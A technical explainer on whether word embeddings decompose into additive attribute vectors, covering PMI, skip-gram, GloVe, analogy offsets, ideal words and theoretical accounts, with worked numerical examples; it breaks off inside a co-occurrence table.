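# Splitting word embeddings into component vectors: the linear-composition hypothesis and its tests

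## Word vectors and vector arithmetic

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word. A program learns these lists from a large body of text, and words with related meanings or grammar get similar lists. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, also start by looking up such a list for each piece of text they receive.

No single entry in the list represents an attribute such as "plural" or "female". According to the linear-composition hypothesis, these attributes are spread across the entries, and a word's vector is approximately a sum of component vectors, one per attribute. Words that share an attribute would share its component. The vector for *queen* would contain a female component that *woman* and *aunt* also contain, and *walked* would share a past-tense component with *went*. Researchers have used several quite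 different methods to test whether the hypothesis is true, how nearly, and for which attributes.

### From contexts to counts

Word vectors rest on a claim that the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth made in the 1950s, now known as the distributional hypothesis: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who meets it only in sentences about sautéing with garlic and serving over rice, and who has seen *spinach* and *chard* in the same company, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. (It is sometimes called water spinach.)

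A program can make the same guess by counting. For each occurrence of a word, it counts the words that appear within, say, four words on either side. In Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia, *pie* appears near *cherry* 442 times and *computer* appears near it twice. *Pie* appears near *digital* 5 times and *computer* 1,670 times, while the counts near *information* are 5 and 3,325. Each word's counts already form a word vector, with one entry per context word. With the full vocabulary as context, the vector has perhaps 10,000 to 50,000 entries, nearly all zero.

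The size of the context window affects which words get similar vectors. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which the nearest words to *Hogwarts* were other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale*, when the window covered two words on each side, and *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy* when it covered five. Narrow windows favor words of the same kind and wide ones favor words on the same topic, so the attributes that can be found in a vector depend partly on the window size chosen before training.

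### Measuring with vectors

We can compare two vectors with the dot product, which multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so both of these vectors have length 5.

The dot product increases with vector length. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) doubles the dot product to 48, although the vector still points the same way. This is a problem with raw counts, because frequent words have large counts everywhere and would look similar to almost any other word. Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing the dot product by both lengths, which gives 24 / (5×5) = 0.96 for the original pair and 48 / (10×5) = 0.96 after the doubling. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Using counts for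 the context words *pie*, *data* and *computer*, Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between *digital* and *information* and 0.018 between *cherry* and *information*.

Projection extracts the part of one vector that lies along another. To project (3, 4) onto (4, 3), we divide their dot product by the squared length of (4, 3), which gives 24/25 = 0.96, and multiply (4, 3) by the result to get (3.84, 2.88). Subtracting this from (3, 4) leaves (−0.84, 1.12), which is at right angles to (4, 3) because their dot product is zero. Given a direction for "female", the same steps can remove the female part of a word vector. But they work for any direction, including one picked at random, so being able to split a vector this way is not evidence that the direction means anything.

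Raw counts have another weakness, which is that *the* occurs near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for it by comparing how often two words occur together with how often chance would bring them together:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Suppose a corpus yields 1,000 pairs of a word and a context word. *Walked* is the word in 100 of them, *yesterday* is the context in 50 and *tomorrow* is the context in 40. If words and contexts were paired at random, we would expect 100×50/1,000 = 5 pairs of *walked* with *yesterday*, and 4 with *tomorrow*. If the corpus actually has 20 and 1, the ratios of actual to expected counts are 4 and 1/4. The PMI values are the base-2 logarithms of these ratios, 2 and −2, so *walked* has the vector (2, −2) over these two contexts.

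Negative values are less reliable than positive ones because they depend on pairs that hardly ever occur. For a pair that never occurs, the logarithm is minus infinity. *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026), a university lecture, points out that two words that never occur together in a corpus are not necessarily opposite in meaning. People often replace every negative value with zero, which turns the example into (2, 0).

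### How skip-gram and GloVe learn

Word2vec, a software package from Google, made short, dense vectors popular: typically 50 to 1,000 entries, hardly any of them zero. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced its skip-gram model, which learns by predicting the neighbors of each word. The usual version uses negative sampling, a shortcut that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, added later that year. It works like this:

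1. Give every word two vectors of random numbers, one for its use as the target and one for its use as a context word.
2. Move through the text one word at a time. At "tablespoon of apricot jam", the target *apricot* and its neighbor *jam* form a true pair.
3. For each true pair, draw some noise words from the vocabulary, such as *aardvark*. Between 5 and 20 work well for a small corpus, and 2 to 5 can be enough for a large one.
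4. Take the dot product of the target vector with each context vector and convert it into a probability that the pair is real, 1 / (1 + e^(−dot product)). A dot product of 0 gives 0.5, and a dot product of 2 gives 0.88.
5. Adjust all these vectors slightly, so that the probability rises for *jam* and falls for the noise words. Then go on to the next pair.

The prediction task is only a way to learn the vectors. After training, the target vectors are the embeddings, and the user either discards the context vectors or adds them to the target vectors. Step 5 applies the distributional idea. If *apricot* and *peach* both keep occurring near *jam*, training pulls their target vectors toward the context vector of *jam*, and so toward each other.

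Very common words would dominate this process, so the program skips most of their occurrences. It drops each occurrence with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold of around 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of the text loses nearly 99% of its occurrences. According to Mikolov and colleagues, this makes training two to ten times faster and improves the vectors of rarer words.

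Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, went back to counting. Their program first tallies how often each word occurs within ten words of each other word, over the whole corpus, with a neighbor d words away adding 1/d to the tally. Then it searches for vectors whose dot products reproduce the logarithms of those tallies:

w_i · c_j + b_i + b_j ≈ log X_ij

Here X_ij is the tally for word i with context word j, w_i and c_j are their vectors, and the two b terms are single numbers that account for how common each word is. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on pairs with higher tallies. A tally of 100 or more gets a weight of 1, a tally of 10 gets about 0.18, and pairs that never occur together get 0. The final embedding is the sum of a word's two vectors.

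The ratio between two words' co-occurrence probabilities shows which contexts distinguish them. In a corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* is only 0.085 times as likely. The ratios are closer to 1 for *water* (1.36) and *fashion* (0.96), which don't help distinguish ice from steam. Logarithms were chosen because they turn these ratios into differences, which vector subtraction can express.

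Pennington and colleagues argue that prediction and counting methods are not dramatically different at a fundamental level, since both draw on the same co-occurrence statistics. Later theoretical work linked skip-gram to pointwise mutual information (PMI).

### Why single coordinates mean nothing

In a count vector each entry has a plain meaning, such as "how often near *pie*". Dense vectors lose this because rotating them all together changes their entries but not their lengths or the angles between them. Take (3, 4) and (4, 3) again and rotate both about the origin by roughly 53 degrees. They become (−1.4, 4.8) and (0, 5). Their dot product is still 24, their lengths 5 and their cosine 0.96, but the first entry of the second vector has gone from 4 to 0. Anyone who took that entry to measure, say, how plural the word is would have to conclude that the word had stopped being plural, even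 though its relation to the other word has not changed.

The same holds in 300 dimensions with the whole vocabulary, and training doesn't favor any orientation. Each run starts from random numbers and ends in its own arbitrary orientation. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of how much vectors vary between runs, notes that all earlier work on the question therefore relied on quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as the cosine.

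Transformations other than rotation also leave the fit to the text unchanged. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, start from the fact that word vectors and context vectors enter the training objectives of word2vec and GloVe only through their products. Multiplying the first coordinate of every word vector by ten and dividing the first coordinate of every context vector by ten therefore leaves the fit unchanged, but it can change the cosines between words. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (30, 4) and (40, 3), and their cosine rises from 0.96 to 0.998. Rotating the space or rescaling it evenly preserves cosines, but most of the other transformations that training permits do not. Cosines between words thus depend in part on which of many equally good solutions the program reached.

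If one vector is the sum of two others, it is still their sum after any rotation or stretch of the whole space. A component vector can therefore represent an attribute even though no single coordinate does. An approximate sum stays approximate too, but a stretch can change how good the approximation looks as measured by cosine or distance.

### The first observation of offsets

The offset between two words is the difference between their vectors, for example *walked* minus *walk*. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) observed in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that pairs of words in the same relation tend to have similar offsets. *Apples* minus *apple* is close to *cars* minus *car*, and pairs related by gender or past tense seemed to follow the same pattern. Their vectors came from a recurrent neural network, a strongly non-linear model that processes text one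 word at a time, and its training included no explicit information about gender or grammar.

A famous example is *king* − *man* + *woman*, which gives a vector close to *queen*. As an illustration with invented two-dimensional vectors, let *man* be (1, 2), *woman* (3, 3) and *king* (2, 6). The offset from *man* to *woman* is (2, 1), and adding it to *king* gives (4, 7). If *queen* is at (4.2, 6.7), it is slightly off the predicted point but may well be the nearest word to it. The four words form a rough parallelogram. Jurafsky and Martin trace this model of analogy to the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed it in 1973.

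With real vectors, a program computes the predicted point and searches the vocabulary for the word with the highest cosine to it, leaving out the three words used in the sum. This exclusion affects how much a correct answer proves. Mikolov and colleagues used the same search in their skip-gram work to get from *biggest* − *big* + *small* to *smallest*, and in their follow-up paper *Madrid* − *Spain* + *France* is nearest to *Paris*.

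That follow-up paper also reports that simply adding the vectors of two words often gives a vector near a third word that combines their meanings. The nearest entry to *Vietnam* + *capital* was *Hanoi*, and the nearest to *Czech* + *currency* was *koruna*. *Russian* + *river* fit the pattern less well, with *Moscow* first and *Volga River* second.

Results like these suggested that word vectors might be sums. Suppose that *king* were the sum of a royal component, a male component and whatever all words for people have in common, and that *man* were the same without the royal component. Subtracting *man* from *king* would leave only the royal component. Adding *woman* would then supply the female component and the common part, giving *queen*. Linguists had long described meanings in a similar way. In the feature lists of the mid-twentieth century, *hen* was female, chicken and adult, while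 *rooster* differed from it only in sex. Those linguists wrote their features down by hand, whereas here something like them seemed to have come from text alone. Vectors built as sums would produce matching offsets, but a search that returns *queen* is not enough to show that the vectors are sums, because it shows only that no other eligible word was closer to the predicted point.

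## What the hypothesis claims and what it assumes

"Word vectors are sums" can mean several things, and the weakest of them is true of any vectors whatever. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact version for the internal states of language models: every concept has a vector, and a state is the sum of the vectors of the concepts it encodes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) counts a whole family of such hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. For word vectors, it helps to separate three claims:

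1. Decomposition: a word vector equals a sum of other vectors.
2. Sharing: all words with an attribute contain the same component vector for it.
3. Independence: each attribute contributes its component regardless of the word's other attributes.

Any word vector can be split into a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. For example, (5.4, 3.4) equals both (5, 3) + (0.4, 0.4) and (100, −20) + (−94.6, 23.4). Hanselowski and Gurevych (2019) accept this in *Analyzing Structures in the Semantic Vector Space*, but argue that only some splits are reasonable. In their view, a component gets its meaning from the words that share it, and they propose a "distributional decomposition hypothesis" to identify the reasonable splits.

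Sharing would fail if the step from male to female pointed one way for commoners and another way for royals, because there would then be no single female component. Even if sharing holds, independence would fail if *queen* contained the same female component as *woman* plus something extra that only female royals have. This extra component would not be surprising, since a queen may be a ruler or a ruler's wife, while a king is nearly always a ruler.

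The hypothesis also has to specify how components combine, and it specifies addition. In *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, Andreas (2019) searches for the attribute vectors whose combinations come closest to the observed vectors, and uses the remaining error as the score. He points out that if we can choose any combination rule after seeing the vectors, we can always get a perfect score, as long as no two items have the same description. For example, we could define the combination of "royal" and "female" as the vector for *queen*.

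### The additive model

Written out, the hypothesis says:

word vector = mean + attribute vectors + remainder

The mean is the average vector of the words under study. The attribute vectors for *queen* would be one for "royal", which must be the same vector that appears in *king*, and one for "female", which must be the same vector that appears in *woman*. The remainder is what is left of a word's vector after subtracting the mean and the attribute vectors. It can contain the interaction (the part that depends on a combination of attributes), the effects of unlisted attributes, and noise from training.

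For many words at once, this becomes a matrix equation, A X = U. Each row of U is a word vector with the mean already subtracted, each row of X is an attribute vector, and A records which word has which attribute:

| | royal | common | female | male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| king | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| queen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, we add the royal vector and the female vector to get *queen*. We know A and U and want X. There is usually no exact solution, so *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the pseudo-inverse, a standard calculation that finds the X with the smallest total squared error.

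The equation is a test only when there are fewer attribute vectors than words. Suppose we gave every word an attribute of its own, such as "is the word *queen*". Then A would have a single 1 in each row, X would be a copy of U, and the fit would be perfect without telling us anything. The same happens whenever the number of independent attribute vectors equals the number of words. ("Independent" matters here. The table has four columns for four words, but "common" is just "not royal" and "male" is just "not female", so once we have the mean there are only two further vectors to find.)

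Longer word vectors don't change this count. The equation treats each coordinate separately, so vectors with 300 entries give 300 separate problems, each with one equation per word and one unknown per attribute vector. For their word test, Guo and colleagues use 278 words and only 45 columns for stems and endings, so the hypothesis could easily fail. They predict each word's vector from a fit to the other words.

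The hypothesis quickly becomes harder to satisfy as the number of attributes grows. Ten attributes with two values each allow 1,024 combinations, and under the hypothesis 20 vectors, two per attribute, account for all of them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) stress in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that this property is not trivial. It need not hold even when a linear classifier, which decides by a weighted sum of the coordinates, can read every attribute off the vectors without error. So a successful classifier for "female" is not yet evidence that "female" contributes only a common component to the vectors of female words.

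### Interaction in four words

Take invented two-dimensional vectors again, with *man* at (1, 2), *woman* at (1, 4), *king* at (5, 2) and *queen* at (5.4, 3.4). If royalty and gender contributed independently, *king* − *man* would equal *queen* − *woman*, since each difference would leave only the change from common to royal. The first is (4, 0) and the second is (4.4, −0.6). Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction:

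king − man − queen + woman = (−0.4, 0.6)

No choice of royalty and gender vectors can produce this, because each vector is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

We can still ask for the best additive fit. The mean of the four words is (3.1, 2.85). The two royal words average (5.2, 2.7), so the royal vector is the difference, (2.1, −0.15), and the common vector is its opposite. In the same way the female vector is (0.1, 0.85) and the male vector is (−0.1, −0.85). Adding them up gives:

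| Word | Actual vector | Mean + royalty + gender | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 2) | (0.9, 2.15) | (0.1, −0.15) |
| woman | (1, 4) | (1.1, 3.85) | (−0.1, 0.15) |
| king | (5, 2) | (5.1, 1.85) | (−0.1, 0.15) |
| queen | (5.4, 3.4) | (5.3, 3.55) | (0.1, −0.15) |

The fit misses every word by a quarter of the interaction, with alternating signs. This error is small partly because the fit uses all four words. If we hide *queen* and predict it from the other three, we get *king* − *man* + *woman* = (5, 4), which misses by the whole interaction, four times as much. The familiar analogy is therefore the smallest possible case of held-out prediction, and a stricter test than measuring how well a sum fits the words used to compute it.

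We could remove the error by adding one more vector for "royal and female, or common and male", which is a product of the two attributes. But then we would have four independent vectors for four words, so any four points would fit. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) study a mathematical model in which such product terms appear under one way of building vectors from text and vanish under another.

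The size of the interaction is usually judged by R², the share of the vectors' total variation around their mean that the sum accounts for. In the example, R² is 99.4%, with 85.3% from royalty and 14.1% from gender. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.6%. But R² can be high even when sharing fails completely for one attribute. If *queen* is moved to (5, 0), the step from male to female is (0, 2) for commoners and (0, −2) for royals. The two steps cancel, so the best female vector is zero and sharing fails for gender. R² is still 83%, all of it from royalty.

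Uselis and colleagues rescale their vectors before computing R² so that a few dominant directions cannot inflate it. That risk is also a reason to judge the hypothesis one attribute at a time. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly notes that whether linear structure appears depends on the embedding model, the test data and the linguistic feature, and asks whether "linear representation" should be called a hypothesis at all.

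### Fixing the zero point

Even when an additive fit is perfect, the attribute vectors are not unique. Add (10, 0) to both royalty vectors in the example and subtract it from both gender vectors:

| Attribute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| royal | (2.1, −0.15) | (12.1, −0.15) |
| common | (−2.1, 0.15) | (7.9, 0.15) |
| female | (0.1, 0.85) | (−9.9, 0.85) |
| male | (−0.1, −0.85) | (−10.1, −0.85) |

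Every word has exactly one royalty vector and one gender vector, so the added and subtracted amounts cancel and no sum changes. But the female vector, which used to point almost straight up, now points almost straight left, nearly the same way as the male one. The words closest to it would be quite different before and after. The difference between female and male is (0.2, 1.7) in both versions, so the data determine such differences but not where to put zero.

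Centring picks out one decomposition by requiring the vectors for each attribute to sum to zero. The "before" column meets this requirement, and the "after" column doesn't. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves that an exactly additive set of vectors has only one centred decomposition. It also gives a criterion for exact additivity: the difference between any two vectors must not depend on the attributes they share.

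Centring gives a component only a relative meaning. The "female" vector represents female as opposed to male within this list of words. If we added neuter words to the list as a third value, the female vector would change even though the female words had not. We therefore cannot carry a component vector unchanged from one vocabulary to another.

### Ideal words

Trager and colleagues call the centred components "ideal words" and developed them for CLIP, a model that represents captions and images as vectors in one common space. For captions such as "an image of a sliced banana", the ideal word for "sliced" is the mean vector of all captions containing that word minus the mean vector of all captions. Adding the ideal words to the overall mean gives the additive approximation closest to the original vectors in squared distance. The proof does not depend on images or captions, so it also applies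 to word vectors, and the royalty and gender vectors computed above are ideal words.

An ideal word is not the vector of any actual word. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) states the additive property as *king* ≈ *royal* + *man*, using the vectors of the real words *royal* and *man*. This claim is more demanding because the vector of *royal* reflects all the typical contexts of that adjective, and the sum includes them. Trager and colleagues compared the two kinds of component on captions that combine 115 adjectives with 245 nouns. The average squared distance from the caption vectors was 0.23 for sums of ideal words and 0.43 for a version made from the vectors of the separate real words.

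They then used the components to label photographs with an adjective and a noun. Comparing each image with all 28,175 full captions got both right 7.7% of the time. Comparing it with only 360 single-word vectors got both right 10.0% of the time using real words and 11.5% using ideal words. On photographs of shoes, full captions did best, at 12.4% compared with 10.8% for ideal words. Replacing a vector with its additive approximation therefore need not lose much useful information, at least for this task.

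The phrase "green house" shows how averaging leaves the meaning peculiar to one combination in the remainder. An image generator given "a photo of a green house" tends to be influenced by the other meaning, a greenhouse. When Trager and colleagues computed "green" by averaging over several objects, adding it to "house" produced houses painted green. When they computed it from "house" alone, strengthening the component made the pictures more like greenhouses.

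Simple averages work only if the list is balanced. If *king* were missing from the four words, the female words would average (3.2, 3.7) and the only male word would be *man* at (1, 2), so the apparent gender difference would be (2.2, 1.7). Most of its first coordinate comes from royalty, which half of the female words have and the male word lacks. Real vocabularies have many such gaps. Solving A X = U by least squares corrects for them if A has a column for royalty.

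Weighting common words more heavily than rare ones also shifts the mean and therefore every component. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* uses frequency-weighted centring in its treatment of NOT, while Trager and colleagues mostly weight all combinations equally.

### Further assumptions

Whoever fills in the matrix A assumes that attributes are discrete and that the list of them is right. Korchinski and colleagues make this explicit in their model, which treats a word as only a list of values, each +1 or −1, for attributes such as feminine or masculine and royal or not. Discrete attributes are plausible for plural and past tense, but less so for *cool*, *warm* and *hot*, which differ in degree. A single column for "hot" would need numbers between 0 and 1 to represent them.

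Leaving an attribute out of A does more damage. If the royal words on a list are mostly old-fashioned and the others mostly modern, and A has no column for age, the calculation will include old-fashionedness in the royal vector, and the fit will look better than it should. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite risk, that a poor fit may result from a missing or badly defined attribute rather than from vectors that are not additive.

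A standard embedding gives a word with several senses only one vector, so *bat* has the same vector for the animal and the piece of sports equipment. Hanselowski and Gurevych argue that training pushes such a vector in several directions at once, so that it becomes the sum of the word's meanings, with the most prominent one contributing most. A table of zeros and ones cannot represent these proportions. They add that components from incompatible contexts can partly cancel, in which case some of the meaning is lost and cannot be recovered by decomposing the final vector. They also doubt that meanings form a discrete set and prefer to think of them as a continuum. Other researchers look for a limited number of separate senses by assuming that each word uses only a few components from a large stock, which can make the decomposition unique under certain conditions.

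The last assumption concerns length, which affects a sum of vectors just as direction does. Many programs compare words only by cosine, so they first scale every word vector to length 1. This scaling can make an exact sum inexact. If *queen* were at (5, 4), the four words in the example would have no interaction, but after scaling each vector to length 1, the interaction would be (−0.06, −0.18). Scaling moves the four points onto a circle (a sphere, in higher dimensions), where they generally no longer form a parallelogram.

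An earlier method for image models, Geodesically Decomposable Embeddings, gets around this by adding the components in a flat space that touches the sphere at the mean, then mapping the sum back onto the sphere. For vectors that were never scaled, this is the same as ordinary addition and subtraction. In *Compositionality with Primitives*, Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) build on this method but compare an image with each component separately instead of adding the components. They find that this is enough to recognize new combinations.

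The training objective alone gives a vector's length no fixed meaning. In word2vec and GloVe, we can stretch the word vectors and compensate in the context vectors, and Trager and colleagues point out that CLIP allows the same exchange between captions and images. The solution that training reaches may still follow the pattern that Hanselowski and Gurevych describe. They read length as the strength of a meaning, since a word that keeps occurring in one kind of context gets pushed further in that direction.

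### What would count against each claim

| Claim or assumption | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Sharing | Offsets for one attribute agree no better than offsets between randomly paired words |
| Independence | Words with the same combination of attributes all miss their predicted sums in the same direction |
| The list of attributes is complete | Remainders resemble each other among words that share an unlisted property |
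| Attributes are discrete | Words with a 1 in the same column spread out along its vector by degree |
| One vector can serve several senses | Words with more senses have larger remainders |
| Length carries meaning | Predictions get no worse after scaling every vector to length 1 |

Four words are too few to test independence. In the example, we cannot tell whether the interaction of (−0.4, 0.6) is a real effect of being both royal and female or an accident of training in the vector for *queen*. If the vectors for *princess* and *duchess* differ from their predictions in the same direction as the vector for *queen*, an accident is unlikely. Differences in unrelated directions would look more like noise or facts about the individual words. As expected, Trager and colleagues found that additive fits for captions were measurably worse for sets that included idioms such as "cold shoulder" and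 "black friday", where the combination has a meaning of its own.

Each of these observations needs a baseline, because some agreement arises by chance or for uninteresting reasons. Guo and colleagues shuffled the rows of A, so that each word got the attributes of another, and solved the equation again. Trager and colleagues ran their captions through a version of CLIP with random, untrained weights. The vectors were still roughly additive, because the captions shared pieces of text, such as "red" in "a red car" and "a red house". For *king*, *queen*, *man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl*, which share no text, the additive pattern appeared only after training. Word2vec starts each word with its own random numbers, so an untrained version has no shared components.

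Even with a good baseline, the word "approximately" in the hypothesis has no threshold. In the vision models that Uselis and colleagues tested, sums of components reached an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. These results are enough to reject the idea that the components are an illusion, but they leave around half of the variation unexplained.

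## Why learning from context could make vectors add up

Neither word2vec nor GloVe trains vectors to add up. Their objectives are based on which words occur near each other and contain no term for attributes, offsets or analogies. If the vectors behave like sums, the cause must be the statistics of text, the way training compresses those statistics, or both. Most theoretical work starts from the values that skip-gram's dot products approach during training.

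### Dot products and PMI

In the toy corpus used earlier, *walked* occurs with *yesterday* 20 times, compared with the 5 times expected by chance. Suppose the program draws one noise word for each true pair, in proportion to word frequency. The two words then appear together 20 times as a true pair and about 5 times as noise, so the best estimate of the probability that a given occurrence is a true pair is 20/25 = 0.8. In skip-gram's formula for this probability, 0.8 requires a dot product of the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. This is the PMI of the two words, in natural instead of base-2 logarithms.

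With five noise words per true pair there are 25 noise encounters, the best probability falls to 20/45, and the dot product becomes log(20/25) = −0.22, which is log 4 − log 5. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived the general rule for k noise words:

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Skip-gram looks for word vectors and context vectors whose dot products reproduce the values in a table. The table has a row for every word, a column for every context word, and PMI − log k in each cell. This is called "implicit matrix factorization" because skip-gram never builds the table.

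The rule is exact only if the vectors have enough entries for every dot product to take its own best value. A few hundred entries per vector are too few for a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so training produces a compromise that favors frequent pairs. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with one noise word per pair, and found that the training objective ended 31.4% away from its best possible value with 100 entries per vector and 7.4% away with 1,000.

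### The ratio condition

PMI can also be written as log [p(c|w) / p(c)], where p(c|w) is the probability of finding c near w. If we subtract the row of *queen* from the row of *king*, p(c) cancels:

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [ p(c|king) / p(c|queen) ]

The same holds for *man* and *woman*. So if the ratio p(c|king) / p(c|queen) equals p(c|man) / p(c|woman) for every context word c, the two offsets are identical in every column, and the four rows form an exact parallelogram. Here are some invented counts per 10,000 context words:

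| Context word | man | woman | Ratio | king | queen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 400 | 100 | 4 | 480 | 120 | 4 |
| throne | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| bee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1/8 |

*He* and *throne* satisfy the condition, although *throne* is forty times as common near the royal words. *Bee* does not, because people write about queen bees but hardly ever about king bees. The base-2 logarithms of the two ratios for *bee* are 0 and −3, so *king* − *man* − *queen* + *woman* is −3 in the *bee* column instead of 0. Interactions in the vectors can therefore come from the text itself.

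The parallelogram carries over from the rows to the much shorter word vectors if the dot products match the table. The shift by log k cancels because we add two words and subtract two, so the vector *king* − *man* − *queen* + *woman* has a dot product of zero with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, this vector must be zero.

Korchinski and colleagues point out that the argument does not establish how nearly equal the ratios are in real text, how many entries the vectors need, or whether some relations emerge earlier in training than others. Earlier researchers tried to fill these gaps by adding assumptions.

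### A random walk through topics

In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) start from a model of how text is generated. A "discourse vector" c represents the current topic and drifts in small random steps. At each step, a word with vector w appears with probability proportional to e^(c · w). The main assumption is that the word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they have no preferred direction. Under this assumption, the normalizing constant Z, which is the sum of e^(c · w) over all words, is nearly the same for every topic.

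Because c barely moves between neighboring words, the chance of seeing w and then v is roughly the average of e^(c · w) × e^(c · v) / Z² over all topics. Multiplying the two exponentials gives e^(c · (w + v)), which already contains a sum of word vectors. For vectors with N entries, the averaging works out to:

log p(w, v) ≈ |w + v|² / 2N − 2 log Z

log p(w) ≈ |w|² / 2N − log Z

Since |w + v|² = |w|² + |v|² + 2(w · v), subtracting log p(w) and log p(v) from the first line leaves PMI(w, v) ≈ (w · v) / N. Levy and Goldberg had derived a similar rule only for vectors with very many entries. In this model the rule holds for shorter vectors, and isotropy requires the number of entries to be far smaller than the number of words.

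However, Arora and colleagues note that the approximation's error can be as large as the PMI itself, and larger than the gap between the right answer to an analogy and the runner-up. They argue that isotropy reduces the error's effect, and report that real word vectors are fairly evenly spread. Korchinski and colleagues object that perfect isotropy would make all directions of the PMI table equally strong, but their strengths differ widely in real text. A later version of the model, in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), draws the topics from a Gaussian distribution that need not be the same in all directions, and is applied to words with several senses.

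### Paraphrases

Another explanation starts from paraphrase. In this literature, one set of words paraphrases another if the two occur in nearly the same contexts. For example, *man* and *royal* together might paraphrase *king*. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney showed in 2017 that if all words are equally frequent, a word's skip-gram vector is the sum of the vectors of the words that paraphrase it. Real vocabularies don't meet this condition, because a few words are extremely common and most are rare.

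Allen and Hospedales dropped this assumption in *Analogies Explained* (2019). For the royal analogy, they compare the passages in which *king* and *woman* occur close together with those in which *man* and *queen* do. If the surrounding words have the same distribution, each pair paraphrases the other. They then rewrite the analogy as an equation between PMI rows:

PMI(queen) = PMI(king) − PMI(man) + PMI(woman) + paraphrase error + dependence errors

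The paraphrase error measures how much the surroundings of the two pairs differ. The dependence errors arise because *king* and *woman* do not occur independently, and neither do *man* and *queen*. The analogy holds if all the errors are small or cancel. The same analysis shows that skip-gram represents differences more faithfully than plain sums. The shift by log k does not cancel in *king* ≈ *man* + *royal*, because it has one word on the left and two on the right.

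Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested whether the paraphrase error is small. They trained skip-gram on 100 million characters of Wikipedia with a context window of five words. Only 16% of the word pairs that the account needs, such as *king* and *woman*, occurred in the same window. The vectors still did about as well on analogies as expected.

For the pairs that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all pairs of the 10,000 most common words by how well they paraphrased a pair such as *man* and *queen*. If paraphrase explained the analogies, *king* and *woman* should rank near the top. But the correct pair's average rank was between 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the type of analogy.

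Counts of three words in one window are sparse in such a small corpus, so the exact ranks are not very reliable. But the vectors were learned from the same corpus, so an explanation of their behavior has to work there too. The equation is still true, since it only rearranges probabilities, but the claim that analogies succeed because the paraphrase error is small does not hold.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proposed another condition in 2019, based on "co-occurrence shifted" PMI, which is the PMI of two words plus the logarithm of the probability that they occur together. This quantity must be the same for every pair in a relation, such as *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*. The four word vectors must also lie in one plane. Fournier and Dunbar consider this unlikely because real offsets are far from parallel.

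### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues replace these geometric assumptions with one about words: each of a word's d attributes, with its value of +1 or −1, affects the word's contexts independently of the others. Write M(i, j) for how many times more often words i and j occur together than chance predicts, so that log M is the PMI. The model makes M a product with one factor per attribute:

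M(i, j) = F₁ × F₂ × … × F_d

Each factor depends only on the two words' values for that attribute. In the simplest version, the attribute has two possible values, and half of the words have each one. The factor is 1 + s if the two words have the same value and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the strength of the attribute, between 0 and 1.

The smallest interesting case has two attributes. Let royalty have strength 0.6 and gender 1/3. Then *king* and *queen*, which agree in royalty but not in gender, occur together 1.6 × 2/3 = 1.07 times as often as chance predicts. The full table follows, with base-2 logarithms in brackets:

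| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.13 (1.09) | 1.07 (0.09) | 0.53 (−0.91) | 0.27 (−1.91) |
| woman | 1.07 (0.09) | 2.13 (1.09) | 0.27 (−1.91) | 0.53 (−0.91) |
| king | 0.53 (−0.91) | 0.27 (−1.91) | 2.13 (1.09) | 1.07 (0.09) |
| queen | 0.27 (−1.91) | 0.53 (−0.91) | 1.07 (0.09) | 2.13 (1.09) |

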